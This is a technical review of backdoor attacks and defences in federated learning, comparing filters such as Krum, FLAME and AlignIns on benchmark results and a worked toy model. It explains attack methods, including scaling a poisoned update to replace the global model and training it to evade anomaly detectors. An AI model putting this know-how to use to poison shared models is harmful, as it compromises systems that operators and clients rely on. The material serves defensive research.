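# Backdoor removal and global-model convergence in federated learning defences

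## Federated training, backdoors and the meaning of convergence

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server keeps the shared model, called the global model. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind applications such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training data is everything a user types.

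The server never inspects the clients' data, so it largely has to trust the updates they send. A client controlled by an attacker can send an update that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Defences discard, shrink or repair suspicious updates, but they also do this to some honest ones, which may make the global model learn more slowly, settle at a worse point or fail to learn. Designers therefore have to track a defence's effect on both the backdoor and the model's learning.

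### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds a global model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters). Call it xₜ. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks m clients, usually at random, and broadcasts xₜ to them.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, often for just a few passes.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and sends the difference to the server. That difference is the client's update, Δᵢ.
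4. The server aggregates the m updates, meaning that it combines them into a single step, and applies the step to get xₜ₊₁.

The standard way to aggregate is to average. This is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

The factor η is the server learning rate. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, showed that plain FedAvg is the case η = 1, where the new global model is exactly the average of the clients' models. With η = 0.1, the server moves only a tenth of the way from the current global model to that average. FedAvg is old for this field, but *FDA-Opt* (2025) still describes it as the most widely used algorithm for federated training.

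McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by how much data it had. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight, because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. Papers use the same name for both versions.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of digit-recognition models. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average was bad. When they started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either model. The broadcast in step 1 gives clients that common starting point in every round. During step 2, the clients' models move apart again as each fits its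 own data, which researchers call client drift.

### Backdoors, and why they look like honest work

A backdoor has a trigger, which is the feature that activates it, and a target, which is the output the attacker wants. The trigger may be artificial, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, or something that occurs naturally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to label cars with racing stripes as birds while classifying other images normally. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) separates backdoors from untargeted attacks, which are meant to stop the model from converging or to make it bad at everything.

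The author of a backdoor wants the opposite of a bad model. *FAROS* (2026) lists two conditions for success: the trigger has to work, and performance on clean inputs has to remain indistinguishable from that of an honest model. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, express the attacker's aim as minimising a sum:

(loss on ordinary examples) + (loss on triggered examples carrying the attacker's label)

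The first term is included because the operator will notice if main-task accuracy (the share of clean test inputs that the global model gets right) collapses and won't deploy the model, which would make the backdoor useless.

In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 20 of the 64 images in each of the attacker's training batches carried the backdoor feature, and the other 44 were ordinary images with correct labels. Much of the malicious client's training is therefore the same as an honest client's. Its update has a large component that improves the main task, which makes it harder for the server to detect the component that ties the trigger to the target.

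When a server averages updates from ten clients, each counts for a tenth, so averaging tends to dilute a backdoor submitted by one client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement. Close to convergence the honest updates roughly cancel, so an attacker who multiplies its own update by m/η, where m is the number of clients per round and η is the server's step size, can make the new global model almost exactly match the model it wants. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, used ten clients per round and a step equivalent to η = 0.1, which makes the multiplier 100. An update scaled up a hundredfold is easy to detect, so they also built a version that adds a penalty to the attacker's training loss for anything the server's anomaly detector would flag as unusual. This costs the attack some strength but makes the update harder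 to distinguish from honest ones.

### Heterogeneity

Malicious updates can blend in much more easily because honest updates differ from one another in both direction and length. Honest updates differ because clients have different data. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, an update that helps the first person's model may do nothing for the second's, or may hurt it. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

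Experimenters usually have one public dataset and need to deal it out unevenly to imaginary clients. The common tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. For a task with K classes, each client i draws its class proportions as

pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α, α, …, α), with K entries,

and then receives examples in those proportions. This is the recipe in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026). A small α gives lopsided clients and a large α gives nearly identical ones. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, who explored a continuous range of α, describe the extremes: as α goes to infinity every client has the same mix, and as α goes to zero each client has examples from a single class.

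In a ten-class task with identical clients and equally common classes, two random images from the same client belong to the same class 10% of the time. Under the formula above, the expected figure is (α + 1)/(10α + 1), which is 19% for α = 0.9, 25% for α = 0.5 and 40% for α = 0.2. Dao and colleagues found these three values of α in different papers on backdoors and reasonably complained that such differences make comparison harder.

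Papers also use α in different sampling schemes, so its value alone doesn't determine how uneven the data are. Hsu and colleagues divide α across the classes, so that each of ten classes gets α/10. Their α = 0.5 therefore corresponds to 0.05 in the formula above, and the same-class figure rises from 25% to 70%. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses a third scheme, which splits each class among the clients by a Dirichlet draw, so clients can also end up with different amounts of data.

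Differences between clients' data can reduce accuracy even without an attack. Hsu and colleagues found that FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to around 35% as the clients' data grew more skewed, with five of 100 clients taking part in each round and each making one pass over its local data. Adding momentum at the server (a running accumulation of past steps) kept accuracy above 75% in the same setting. A poor result under a defence may therefore owe much to the data split or the optimiser, so the useful comparison is with undefended training under identical conditions.

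### Three ways to harm convergence

Convergence is the approach of the global model to a stable solution. A defence can slow convergence, make it less steady or lead to a worse solution, and it can cause one of these problems without the others.

Ten honest clients train a model with one parameter. Eight of them have similar data, and their best value is 0. The other two have unusual data, and their best value is 10. Each client's loss is the squared distance from its own best value, so the average loss is lowest at 2. In every round, each client sends an update that covers half the distance from the current model to its best value. Under FedAvg with η = 1, the gap between the model and 2 then halves every round. A model that starts at 18 gets within 1 of the solution in four rounds.

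Suppose a defence halves every update. The model still moves towards 2, but more slowly. The gap shrinks by a quarter per round instead of a half, and getting within 1 of the solution takes ten rounds. This requires more time and communication, which is manageable for an operator who can run more rounds.

A defence can also make the model fluctuate more between rounds. Suppose instead that the model is already at the correct value of 2, and the defence discards five of the ten updates at random, as a crude stand-in for a filter whose mistakes vary from round to round. Eight clients send −1 and two send +4, so the full average is zero. The average of the five remaining updates is −1 if they include neither unusual client, zero if they include one, and +1 if they include both. The model therefore moves away from 2 in four rounds out of nine, on average. It is right on average but never settles.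 A lower η would reduce the swings but slow training. Something similar happens with real networks: Hsu and colleagues found that training error was more volatile when data were more skewed, and that runs with few clients per round struggled to converge within 10,000 rounds. A filter that keeps few updates may cause the same difficulty.

**Settling at the wrong solution.** Suppose that the defence rejects the two unusual clients in every round because their updates lie far from the majority. The model moves smoothly and quickly to 0 and stays there, so a plot of the parameter against rounds would look excellent. But the average loss over all ten clients is 20 when it could have been 16, and for the two excluded clients it is 100 when it could have been 64. The defence has increased the residual error, which is the part of the error that remains however long training runs.

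Real defences mix the three. FedAvg is not a perfect baseline either. Reddi and colleagues note that if clients keep a constant learning rate during local training, client drift still has an effect however many rounds the server runs. Careful tuning reduces the effect of heterogeneity but doesn't remove it.

### Where a defence can act

The server can filter updates before aggregation by examining each one and discarding those it judges suspicious. It can also use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of updates can move the result. Or it can use post-aggregation repair, which alters the finished global model to erase a backdoor, for example by fine-tuning it on clean data or pruning neurons.

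Dao and colleagues count another group of defences, in which the clients themselves use protective training. The choice of defence also depends on what the server can access. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, so the server can't filter individual updates unless someone changes the protocol.

### The trade-off

At the toy model's solution, the honest clients send eight updates of −1 and two of +4. An attacker who wants to push the parameter up then sends +3. A rule that rejects updates far from the majority can't reject the +3 without also rejecting both +4s. The server can't tell that the +4s come from real data and the +3 does not, because it receives only the updates and the data stays on the clients' devices.

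Researchers have reported this problem for years. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that a federated server must accept models that are inaccurate and far from the current one, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, found that attempts to filter out attackers also filtered out users whose data were simply diverse. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) states that existing defences struggle to tell whether a deviation comes from non-IID data or from a backdoor. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, note that wrongly flagging honest clients lowers the model's accuracy even when the defence correctly identifies the attackers. Fenaux and colleagues point out that even a strict filter must admit some updates if the model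 is to learn at all, so a backdoor update that deviates little enough will pass.

The trade-off described so far arises when a server moves a threshold while using the same evidence. Better evidence can reduce it. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, built a filter that scores updates on several kinds of evidence at once, then removed its components one at a time. Against an attack that scales up malicious updates, adding a test of whether related features of an update fit together raised the detection rate (the share of malicious updates caught) from 92% to 99%. It also lowered the false rejection rate (the share of honest updates discarded) from about 22% to 18%. Against a stealthier attack that imitates honest updates layer by layer, adding records of past rounds raised detection from 67% to nearly 100%, but also raised false rejections from 18% to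 23%.

In one run against the stealthier attack, with α = 0.3, Subramanian and colleagues found that the filter rejected updates from five honest clients 83% of the time, against 19% for the other honest clients. The five clients' mix of classes was not especially uneven, so label skew, which α controls, does not explain why they resembled attackers. Main-task accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the final round. Perhaps the model had little to learn from those clients, or perhaps accuracy on one shared test set is too coarse a measure to show what it failed to learn from five clients in a hundred.

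## How backdoor removal and convergence are measured together

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by its main-task accuracy and its attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Neither measure is much use alone. A server could keep out every backdoor by ignoring every update, but its model would never learn anything. With FedAvg, the model usually learns the main task well but also learns the backdoor.

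The two numbers can be misleading even when reported together, because they depend heavily on which rounds the researchers average over and on whether they start from an untrained model or one that has already converged.

### BackFed's two experiments

Papers on federated backdoors differ on most of these choices, which is why Dao and colleagues built BackFed. The 2025 version includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its main image task is CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients with α = 0.5, and the server picks ten clients per round. The attacker controls ten of the 100 clients but can't influence which ones the server picks, so the number of malicious updates varies, and about a third of rounds have none.

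Dao and colleagues measure attack success in one experiment and accuracy in another. The attack experiment begins with 2,000 rounds of ordinary FedAvg and no attackers, which brings the model to 74% accuracy. Three stages of 300 rounds follow:

1. The server switches to the defence and keeps training, still with no attack. This is the warm-up.
2. The attack begins. Any malicious client that the server picks sends a poisoned update.
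3. The attack stops and training continues, which shows how long the backdoor lasts.

The warm-up lets the global model adjust to the defence before the attack begins. It needs to adjust because a defence changes the clients' later updates as well as how the server combines them. For example, if the server limits how far the global model can move in a round, the next round's clients start from a different model and send different updates.

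In the accuracy experiment, Dao and colleagues train a model from scratch under the defence, with no attacker, and average its accuracy over the last 30 rounds. Any shortfall against FedAvg is then due to the defence. This is a sensible way to isolate the defence's effect on accuracy, but it means that BackFed measures accuracy and attack success rate on different models. If a model trained under a defence learned well without an attacker but badly during an attack, the defence would still get a good accuracy score.

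### Accuracy with no attacker

These are the results for the defences that change the aggregation rule:

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | Averages the updates | 74.8 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks updates that are longer than a set limit | 73.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest | 70.8 |
| RFA | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to the updates | 68.9 |
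| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 68.2 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 54.1 |
| Robust learning rate | Reverses the step for parameters where too few clients agree on its direction | 27.9 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to updates that resemble one another | 10.2 |

These figures almost certainly come from CIFAR-10, although Dao and colleagues don't name the dataset and put the figures in an appendix section on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes. FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what a model would get by guessing at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes, while guessing among FEMNIST's 62 would give less than 2%. FedAvg's 74.8% is also close to the 74% they report for their CIFAR-10 starting model.

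Without an attack, the model loses 1.5 points with norm clipping and more than 20 with the median, and FoolsGold prevents it from learning at all. The figures don't show whether a weak model, such as the median's, was still improving when training ended or had settled at a worse solution. More rounds would help in the first case, but the second calls for a different rule. Slow learning is a real possibility for some rules, because Dao and colleagues fixed the server learning rate at 0.1 for every defence that uses one.

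### Detection and false rejection

For defences that filter whole updates, BackFed adds the detection rate, which Dao and colleagues compute over rounds with an attacker, and the false rejection rate, which they compute over rounds without one. In the table below, detection and attack success are for an attack whose trigger is a small, fixed patch of pixels. The last two columns are for training without attackers.

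| Filter | What it checks | Detection (%) | Attack success (%) | False rejection (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (FedAvg) | Nothing | 0 | 58.2 | 0 | 74.8 |
| FLDetector | Consistency with the client's past updates | 20.0 | 51.9 | 5 | 74.1 |
| DeepSight | Signs of backdoor training inside each model | 10.4 | 68.2 | 25.6 | 73.7 |
| FLAME | Whether an update falls in the main cluster | 11.5 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 72.6 |
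| Multi-Krum | Distance to the nearest other updates | 83.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| RFLBAT | Clusters in a compressed version of the updates | 36.2 | 39.0 | 7.7 | 70.7 |
| BackdoorIndicator | Performance on a test task that the server plants | 66.6 | 81.6 | 99.1 | 61.3 |

The share of honest updates that a filter discards is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the global model loses. FLAME discarded 39% of them and ended with accuracy 2.2 points below FedAvg's, while RFLBAT discarded 8% and ended 4.1 points below.

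Multi-Krum has a perfect false rejection rate only because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. It discards exactly that many updates, so when nobody attacks it discards nothing and should behave exactly like FedAvg. Yet its accuracy is 2.3 points lower. If the same version of Multi-Krum produced both figures, that gap reflects chance or some unrelated difference in settings, and the gaps between FedAvg and each of FLAME, DeepSight and FLDetector are no larger.

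A defence can achieve a high detection rate by rejecting nearly every update. BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update in one of the other attacks, but only 13.7% of the updates it rejected were malicious. That is roughly the malicious share of all updates in rounds with an attacker, so the filter hardly distinguished malicious clients from honest ones. The global model's 61.3% accuracy is surprisingly high, because with ten clients per round and a false rejection rate of 99.1%, the model would receive about one honest update every eleven rounds. The accuracy and the false rejection rate may come from different runs.

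On CIFAR-10, FLAME discarded 39% of updates but caught only 11.5% of the malicious ones. Discarding the same number at random would have caught about 39%. The attack succeeded 84% of the time under FLAME, up from 58% with no defence. Each honest update that a filter discards gives the remaining malicious updates a larger share of the average.

These rankings change with the dataset. Switching to FEMNIST, with the same type of attack, raised DeepSight's detection rate from 10% to 94% and lowered Multi-Krum's from 83% to 26%.

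A filter that catches the attackers may still not lower the attack success rate. One of BackFed's attacks, IBA, trains a small network to generate triggers that work well against the current global model. IBA succeeded 100% of the time under all six filters, although Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator caught 99%. Dao and colleagues write that detection drops to near-random or ineffective levels against attacks of this kind, but Multi-Krum's figures don't support that.

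Their other explanation is more convincing. On CIFAR-10, they found success rates of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the triggers resemble natural features of the target class closely enough that even a clean model misclassifies the inputs. Part of the measured success is therefore not a backdoor, and no filter on updates could remove it. The obvious control is to apply the same trigger to a model trained without an attacker and report that rate as the baseline.

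### Averages, peaks and lifespans

Because the attack success rate changes from round to round, Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack. This leaves out the early rounds, when the model is still learning the backdoor. They also report the highest rate in any round. A third measure, lifespan, is the number of rounds the rate stays above 50% after the attack stops.

For the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, FedAvg and the median have similar averages, at 58% and 60%. The median has the worse peak, 91% against 71%, but its backdoor lasts for only six rounds after the attack stops, compared with 263 for FedAvg. Differences in step size may explain part of this gap, since a model trained with larger steps also forgets faster. The peak matters more to an operator who might deploy the model during an attack, while lifespan matters more to one who expects short attacks followed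 by plenty of clean training.

With the robust learning rate, the attack success rate averaged 11% and peaked at 100%, and the lifespan was 97 rounds. This suggests that the model's predictions changed sharply between rounds, which can happen without a backdoor. If the model assigns nearly every image to one class, the attack success rate will be close to 100% when that class is the attacker's target and close to zero when it isn't. This explanation is plausible because the robust learning rate reached only 27.9% accuracy when training from scratch, but accuracy from the same rounds is needed to confirm it or rule it out.

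Lifespan depends heavily on the 50% threshold. Under FedAvg, a backdoor that used rare natural images as its trigger averaged 47% and peaked at just over 50%, yet had a lifespan of zero. Many lifespans in BackFed are 299 rounds, which means only that the backdoor was still working when the experiment ended.

Results also depend on the attack's code. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their published results. The earlier version gives the example of A3FL, another attack that optimises its trigger. Its code allowed poisoned images to have pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly weaker once Dao and colleagues fixed this. A defence that appeared to fail against the original code may therefore have been tested against an attack that is impossible with real images.

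### Starting from a converged model

In the ten-client toy model, training took four rounds to get close to the solution with full updates and ten rounds when every update was halved. If training starts at the solution, halving makes no difference because the honest updates average zero there.

When an experiment starts from a converged model, researchers can still detect fluctuation and drift towards a wrong solution, at least if the run is long enough, but they cannot detect slow convergence.

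Halving every update slows both convergence and the backdoor. An experiment that starts from a converged model and runs a short attack therefore counts the backdoor's delay in the defence's favour but doesn't measure how much the defence slows the rest of training. According to *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022), defences rarely remove all the poisoned data, so attack success rises more slowly than accuracy but reaches 100% if training continues for long enough. A 300-round attack could easily be too short to distinguish delay from removal.

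Starting experiments late in training is still reasonable, because an attacker can replace the global model most easily near convergence and one trained model can serve as the starting point for dozens of experiments. BackFed's separate runs from scratch also show when a defence slows training enough to lower final accuracy, but they would not show that a defence took twice as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

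Some defences start late by design. In *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), clients train against imitation triggers so that the model relies less on the attacker's. The clients construct these imitations from a global model that has already roughly converged, so the system runs plain FedAvg until a chosen round. This benefits the operator because the defence can't slow early training, but it also leaves the model undefended against an attacker who is active in those rounds. An experiment in which the attack begins later won't reveal this weakness.

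### Rounds to a target accuracy

The direct way to detect slow convergence is to choose a target accuracy and count the rounds the model takes to reach it. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) when testing Horus, their method for clients whose data and model architectures both differ. Horus shares only small add-on matrices and filters clients by the structure of those matrices. The experiments ran for 200 rounds with ten clients, a fifth of them attacking from round 20.

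With Horus, accuracy levelled off early at a high value and then fluctuated less than with the other defences. Two other defences were the next fastest, and Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean were noticeably slower. Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against rounds but give no round counts, so it is hard to say how many extra rounds the slower rules need.

The study is only partial evidence about backdoor defences. Its attacks are meant to reduce accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, so there is no attack success rate to compare with training speed. The attacks also make it difficult to tell how much of the slowness comes from the aggregation rule. A comparison with FedAvg without attackers would separate the two effects. The clients also did ten passes of local training before the first shared round, so the convergence curves don't begin with untrained models.

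Rounds to a target has a flaw of its own, which the toy model shows. Suppose that the target is to get within 1 of the correct value, 2, starting from 18. FedAvg takes four rounds. The filter that rejects the two unusual clients halves the parameter in every round:

18 → 9 → 4.5 → 2.25 → 1.125 → 0.5625

It reaches the target range after three rounds, sooner than FedAvg, because it passes through that range on the way to a wrong solution. Two rounds later it is outside the range, and it never returns. Reports of the number of rounds needed to reach the target should therefore also include the final accuracy.

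The choice of target also matters. Judging by the final accuracies in BackFed, five of the seven alternative aggregation rules would probably not reach a target of 70%, so they would have no count. A target of 50% would give a count for all of them except the robust learning rate and FoolsGold, but would ignore the last and often slowest part of training. Plotting the whole curve avoids having to choose a target, and researchers who have run the experiment already have the data.

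### Worst clients in decentralised training

Measurement gets harder when there is no single global model to test. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) presents a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each client trains its own model, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and mixes the models it receives into its own. The standard set-up has 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and the attacker controls three clients.

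Since every client ends up with a different model, Bouchiha and colleagues report the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success rate among the honest clients, along with average accuracy. The extremes matter because an average can look good even when some clients have a compromised model. When the task was to recognise human activities from phone sensors and there was no server, average accuracy stayed acceptable even though three of the defences let attack success reach nearly 100%. Accuracy also failed to reveal the attacks when there was a server, as all the defences kept it at 94% or above while attack success ranged from about 16% to 84%.

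That lower figure of 16% probably doesn't indicate a surviving backdoor, because the measured rate seems to include inputs whose correct label is the attacker's target. The activity task has six classes, so about one test input in six belongs to the target class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, the best defences ended at 11% to 12%, which is also close to the target class's share. A study that excludes inputs from the target class can report figures near zero for an equally clean model, so attack success rates from different papers may not be comparable even when the attack is the same.

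Bouchiha and colleagues also found cases where one measure improved and another didn't. On CIFAR-100, they trained for 500 rounds without an attack, then 100 more with an attack scheduled. Under most defences, IBA's peak success rate was lower than on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor lasted for more than 40 rounds under nearly all of them. On evenly split CIFAR-10, DeepSight had the lowest worst-client accuracy of the 13 defences, about 81%, and its attack success rate was only middling, so its users would lose accuracy without gaining much protection.

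Ordinary training settings can change the result as much as the choice of defence. On a traffic-sign dataset, raising the batch size (the number of examples a client processes per training step) from 16 to 64 cut the highest attack success rate under the FLAME defence from 51% to 10%. The lowest accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 92.6%.

### Cut-offs that reverse a ranking

BackFed's figures show that it is unreliable to judge a defence by a simple pass mark, such as accuracy within 5 points of FedAvg and an attack success rate below 5%.

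In one attack on CIFAR-10, each malicious client plants a piece of the trigger. Norm clipping lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and leaves attack success at 9.5%, while Krum lowers accuracy by 6.6 points and leaves attack success at 1.8%. Both fail the pass mark above. If the limit on attack success rises to 10%, only norm clipping passes. If the limit on lost accuracy rises to 7 points instead, only Krum passes. Which defence passes therefore depends on the limits chosen, and either pair would look reasonable in a paper.

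BackFed tested 13 aggregation rules and filters other than FedAvg against this attack. Only Multi-Krum meets the original pass mark, and it had the advantage of being given the number of attackers.

Abacha and colleagues use limits more defensibly, as bounds on their results. They report that FedSurrogate stayed within 3 points of FedAvg in every setting they tested, with attack success below 2.1% and false rejections below 10%. The nearest comparably effective defence had a false rejection rate of 31% to 32%. A bound that holds in every setting is harder to achieve than a good average, but a defence would meet it whether it lost 2.9 points in every setting or in only one, with no loss in the others.

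### Four defences on one plot

Researchers can instead plot the two measures against each other without choosing a cut-off. With attack success on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the best position is the top left. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a dominated defence, however they weigh accuracy against security.

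BackDFL is useful here because both measures come from the same experiment. The figures below are for data split unevenly among the clients and for Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. MMAD is a filter that scores updates on several distance measures. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy, then the highest attack success rate, among honest clients, in per cent.

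| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMAD | 79.0 / 17.8 | 91.2 / 81.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 79.2 / 26.1 | 94.1 / 11.5 |
| FLAME | 77.5 / 23.9 | 93.0 / 6.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 74.5 / 20.5 | 89.9 / 77.3 |

On CIFAR-10, MMAD dominates both FLAME and Multi-Krum, with higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. It doesn't dominate the trimmed mean, which is 0.2 points more accurate but has an attack success rate 8.3 points higher. Such a small accuracy gain could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated, and MMAD would then dominate all three.

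On traffic signs, FLAME and the trimmed mean each dominate both MMAD and Multi-Krum. No operator should choose MMAD here, although it previously had the best position on the plot against the same attack. Neither FLAME nor the trimmed mean dominates the other, because FLAME has 5.1 points less attack success but also 1.1 points less accuracy.

An undominated defence may still be a bad one. Against IBA on the same uneven split of CIFAR-10, MMAD had the lowest attack success rate of all 13 defences, so no other defence dominated it, but the attack still succeeded 77% of the time on the worst-affected client.

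## What is lost when suspicious updates are discarded

A filter gives each update a score, usually for its distance from the other updates or its similarity to them. The server then sets a threshold or sorts the updates into clusters, drops the outliers and averages the rest. When the filter drops honest updates, the average gets noisier because it covers fewer clients, and if the filter keeps dropping the same clients, the model stops learning from their data. An operator can often make up for the noise by training for longer, but extra rounds don't help the model learn from clients whose updates are always dropped.

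### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, the first aggregation rule with a proven guarantee against clients that can send anything. They first proved that averaging has no such guarantee, because a single malicious client that knows the other updates can choose its own to make the average equal any vector. Giving the clients unequal fixed weights doesn't prevent this.

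A natural alternative is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding attackers can defeat this. One sends an extreme update that drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant updates when it computes a score. Given n updates, of which the server assumes that up to f are malicious, it works like this:

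1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The total is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the rest.

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1. Many experimenters set m = n − f, which discards as many updates as there are assumed attackers.

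The toy model from earlier shows what the choice of f does. At the correct solution, eight honest clients send −1, two honest clients with unusual data send +4, and an attacker sends +3. The right step is zero, and averaging all eleven updates gives +0.27. With f = 1, each update has eight neighbours. An update of −1 scores 16, the attacker's +3 scores 98 and each +4 scores 151. Multi-Krum with m = n − f then gives:

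| Assumed attackers (f) | Updates kept | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Eight −1s, the attacker's +3, one +4 | −0.10 |
| 2 | Eight −1s, the attacker's +3 | −0.56 |
| 3 | Eight −1s | −1.00 |

With f = 1, the true number of attackers, Multi-Krum keeps the attacker and discards an honest client. Its step is still closer to zero than FedAvg's because the two errors partly cancel. Only f = 3 removes the attacker, but it gives the largest error of the three.

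Krum's guarantee doesn't cover biased local datasets, because Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient (the direction and steepness of the loss). *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference, lists biases in local datasets among the failures that a system should tolerate, alongside software bugs and attackers. Treating bias as a failure made sense for a company splitting one dataset across its own machines, but in federated learning biased local datasets are normal.

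The guarantee also requires honest updates to be close to the true gradient. With 20 clients, four of them attackers, the typical distance must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. As the model converges, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise in the updates doesn't, so the condition eventually fails. Training on larger batches reduces the noise and delays the failure.

Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum, but it had no proof of its own until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average, and measure the rule by the worst-case value of this ratio. For 20 clients and four attackers, their bounds put the worst case between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4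 for Multi-Krum when it keeps 16 updates. The ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which rule has the better worst case.

Krum's disadvantage is easier to see when nobody attacks. If 11 of 20 honest clients send 0 and the other nine send 1, the average is 0.45, but Krum outputs 0 because it selects a single client's update. Multi-Krum with f = 0 and m = 20 averages all 20 updates and outputs 0.45.

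### Filters that use clusters or directions

A clustering filter groups updates instead of ranking them one by one. In the version of FLAME that Subramanian and colleagues tested, the server clusters updates that point in similar directions and requires a cluster to contain more than half of all updates. It discards everything outside the cluster, then clips the remaining updates and adds noise. The server can keep an unusual client's update if enough intermediate updates link it to the main group. A small group of honest clients with distinctive data can't form their own cluster, however similar their updates are.

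The server can also cluster the clients' models by their predictions. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) describes DifFense, in which the server alters a few validation images step by step to make the clients' models disagree as much as possible. It then clusters the models into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect if it is far enough from the larger one. DifFense doesn't need to read the models' parameters.

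AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, proposed, scores directions at two levels of detail:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model, which measures how closely their overall directions agree.
2. For every parameter, the updates vote on whether it should go up or down. The server then takes the 30% of parameters that each update changes most and computes the share of them that move the way the majority voted.
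3. The server discards an update if either figure is more than one standard deviation from the median.
4. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length, then averages.

Xu and colleagues used the directions of updates because their lengths shrink as the model converges and so carry less information. The test in step 3 rejects updates whose agreement with the majority vote is too far above or below the median. When they built an attacker that copied the majority vote exactly, the test detected it because its agreement was 100%.

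They also trained models without an attack, using 20 clients in every round. The uneven split has α = 0.5, and the figures are percentage accuracies.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 89.5 | 85.1 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| AlignIns | 88.6 | 83.8 | 63.5 | 59.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.0 | 70.9 | 51.3 | 45.1 |

On CIFAR-10, uneven data increase Multi-Krum's accuracy loss relative to FedAvg from 2.5 to 14.2 points, while AlignIns's loss rises only from 0.8 to 1.3. A client with unusual data often sends an update far from the others, which Multi-Krum penalises. The update's direction, which AlignIns checks, may still agree with the majority on the most important parameters, although AlignIns's larger loss on CIFAR-100 suggests that this is less reliable with more classes.

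### False rejections built into the threshold

A high false rejection rate might suggest that honest updates look malicious, but often it mostly reflects how the experimenters set the threshold.

Subramanian and colleagues ran Multi-Krum on ten updates per round, one of them malicious, and always kept five. The filter accepted the malicious update 57% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from random selection. It therefore kept an average of 4.43 of the nine honest updates and rejected 51% of them. No scoring method could have reduced this loss below 44%, because keeping only five updates means discarding at least four of the nine honest ones.

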